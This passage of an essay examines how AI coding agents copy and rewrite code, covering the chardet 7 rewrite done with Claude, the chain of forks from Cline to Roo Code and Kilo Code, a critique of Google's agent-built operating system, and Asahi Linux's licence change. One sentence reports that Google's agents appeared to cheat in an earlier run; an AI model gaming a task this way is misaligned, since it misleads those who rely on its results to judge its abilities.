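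The dispute also affected people who had no part in it. Feldroy (2026), in *Cookiecutter, Chardet, and the Cascade*, describes fixing a warning in Cookiecutter, a tool that creates new projects from templates. A dependency that accepted only chardet versions below 7 caused the warning. Raising that limit would have been simple, but Feldroy first had to consider whether version 7's new licence was valid.

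The agent cut the time needed to write the code from months to days, but some distributors had still not accepted the result almost five months later. Testing also took time, and Blanchard says some faults in the code for compatibility with version 6 took weeks to fix. Writing code faster does not speed up a project's other work to the same degree, as Moonshot also found when it had to test Muon at large scale.

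### Coding agents that fork one another

The developers of coding agents also borrow heavily from one another, often by the much simpler method of forking. A coding agent connects a language model to a programmer's files and tools so the model can edit code and run commands. Morph's *Kilo Code vs Cline in 2026* dates Cline, one of the most popular, to 2024, when it was called Claude Dev. Roo Code began as a fork of Cline, and Kilo Code began in 2025 as a fork of Roo Code.

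| Program | Basis | What its developers carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | Fork of Cline | Cline's code at the time of the fork |
| Kilo Code, 2025 | Fork of Roo Code | Every Roo Code feature; some features from Cline |
| Kilo's command-line program | Fork of OpenCode | OpenCode's code |
| Kilo Code, April 2026 | OpenCode's server | Roo Code features such as custom modes and project rules |
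| ZooCode | Fork of Roo Code | Roo Code's code |

Forking gave Kilo's developers a complete product at once. Kilo's *Roo or Cline?* says that its features were identical to Roo Code's on the first day, and that the company wanted to combine the best of Roo Code and Cline. Kilo's developers could also take later fixes from Roo Code. Their release notes record that they merged Roo Code 3.21.5 into Kilo Code 4.42.0, including a fix to how the program handled addresses for the Qdrant database. SGLang's developers had no such simple way to adopt the change when vLLM's developers replaced their own flawed engine.

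This arrangement ended when Roo Code closed. Its makers announced the closure on 21 April 2026, after 3 million installations, and the repository became read-only on 15 May. Amplifying (2026) reports that Roo Code's makers directed users to Cline or ZooCode. Kilo had released its rebuilt extension on 2 April but also kept an older one, version 5, that still ran code from Roo Code (Kilo, 2026). Users who stayed on version 5 could no longer get new fixes from Roo Code's developers.

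A feature can outlast the code that first provided it. Kilo Code got custom modes by copying files from Roo Code, and its developers kept the feature when they rebuilt the extension on a different base. A search for Roo Code's files might find little in the new extension, although a user switching from Roo Code would recognise much of it.

The common ancestry matters for safety because these programs control what a model may do on a user's computer. Cline was designed to require a person's approval at each step. If the approval code had an error before the forks, Roo Code and Kilo Code would probably have inherited it, and testing the three against one another might not reveal it.

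### Systems that nobody checked for copying

Companies often present a large program written by agents as evidence of what their models can do, but the evidence is weaker if the agents copied the code. In May 2026 Google reported that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92, using 2.6 billion tokens. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) criticised Google for not checking where the code came from, in *Did Google’s AI agents really build an operating system for $916?*

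Small operating systems are a common exercise for computer science students, and many are public, so the agents could have reproduced one from memory or found one online. Google had acknowledged this problem, but it reported no comparison with existing systems and no search of the agents' logs. It also did not release the code, the logs or the prompt, which ran to many thousands of lines, so nobody outside the company could make these checks. The agents had appeared to cheat in an earlier run, after which Google added safeguards and started again.

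Rabanser and colleagues question the originality of the agents' work, though they did not show that the agents copied anything. Even without direct copying, patterns learned from public operating systems could make this task much easier than writing a new kind of program. The researchers accept that the experiment adds to the evidence that agents can work for long periods without getting stuck.

The chardet case suggests that checks for copying should include both a similarity test and the logs. The log showed that Claude had read a 567-line file from the old program, which JPlag's similarity score of 1.30 per cent would not have revealed. Without that score, a reader of the log might have assumed that much of the file ended up in the new version. Neither check would reveal what the model had memorized from training, although Blanchard's memory test gives some idea of it. These results cover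 one library and one model, so they don't show how often AI-generated code repeats existing code in general.

### Tracing and repairing rewritten code

AI rewriting also makes it easier to hide deliberate copying. In November 2026 the developers of Asahi Linux, a version of Linux for Apple computers, said that others had taken unfinished code from their personal forks, and that some had published it without credit and some had used language models to disguise its origin. Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026) reports that the project is moving all its code from the MIT licence to the GPL, a stricter, copyleft licence.

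The Asahi developers wrote that the MIT licence explicitly allowed what had happened. This overstates what the licence allows, since it requires anyone who copies the code to keep the copyright notice. The GPL should help against companies that put Asahi's code into closed products. It will do less against rewriting, because the original's licence does not apply to a rewritten program that is legally independent.

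The change may also discourage honest borrowing. Jahanshahi and colleagues found that developers copy more from projects with permissive licences. Some BSD developers, who prefer such licences, have criticised Asahi's decision, and OpenBSD's support for Apple computers relies on Asahi's program for starting the machine. If other projects respond to disguised copying in the same way, AI rewriting could reduce open sharing, even though it makes borrowing easier for anyone willing to ignore the licence.

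Tracing a program's ancestry is also less useful for repairing it after a rewrite. Neither shared commits nor matching hashes would connect chardet 7 with chardet 6. The package name would, but an auditor who relied on it could treat two very different programs as one. Version 7.4.3, for example, fixed a crash that occurred when a web page's declared encoding contained a null byte. The rewrite apparently introduced the fault, so distributors who had stayed on version 6 did not need the fix.

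A flaw in chardet version 6 might be absent from version 7, or Claude might have made the same mistake again. The surest way to find out is to give the new program the input that triggers the flaw in the old one. This works however different the code looks, but someone first has to know that the two programs are related. The shared name makes this obvious for chardet, but the name of a disguised rewrite would not reveal the connection.

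Starting from an empty repository may keep an agent from repeating some flaws, because it has no insecure code around it to imitate. But the agent's model could still have learned the same flaws in training.

### Whether a rewrite is an independent check

Two programs can be separate works in law and still share errors. Chardet 7 contains the same pairs of substitute characters as version 6, and its links between encodings and languages come from Blanchard's earlier research. If one of those links is wrong, both versions could make the same mistake, even though they have almost no code in common. JPlag would not detect this, because it compares the form of the code and does not check whether the facts in it are correct.

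Blanchard also ran old versions of chardet during the rewrite and looked at their output. This is a sensible way to check compatibility, but an error in the old program can become the expected answer, as with ports tested against Hugging Face's Transformers.

Programs written by the same AI model can share errors even if their developers have never looked at each other's work. If two teams ask Claude for a training library, both libraries may average a loss incorrectly in the same way, and neither repository would record a common source. Nobody has shown how often this happens. For an important calculation, a team could reduce the risk by having a person, or a different company's model, write a second version from the original paper without access to the first program or its results.

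Firefox's current detector, chardetng, already provides one fairly independent check of this kind for encoding detection. Henri Sivonen wrote it in another programming language without reusing code from Mozilla's old detector, the ancestor of chardet. If chardetng and chardet 7 agree on a difficult file, that is better evidence of the right answer than agreement between chardet 6 and 7, provided Claude did not take the relevant part of its design from chardetng.
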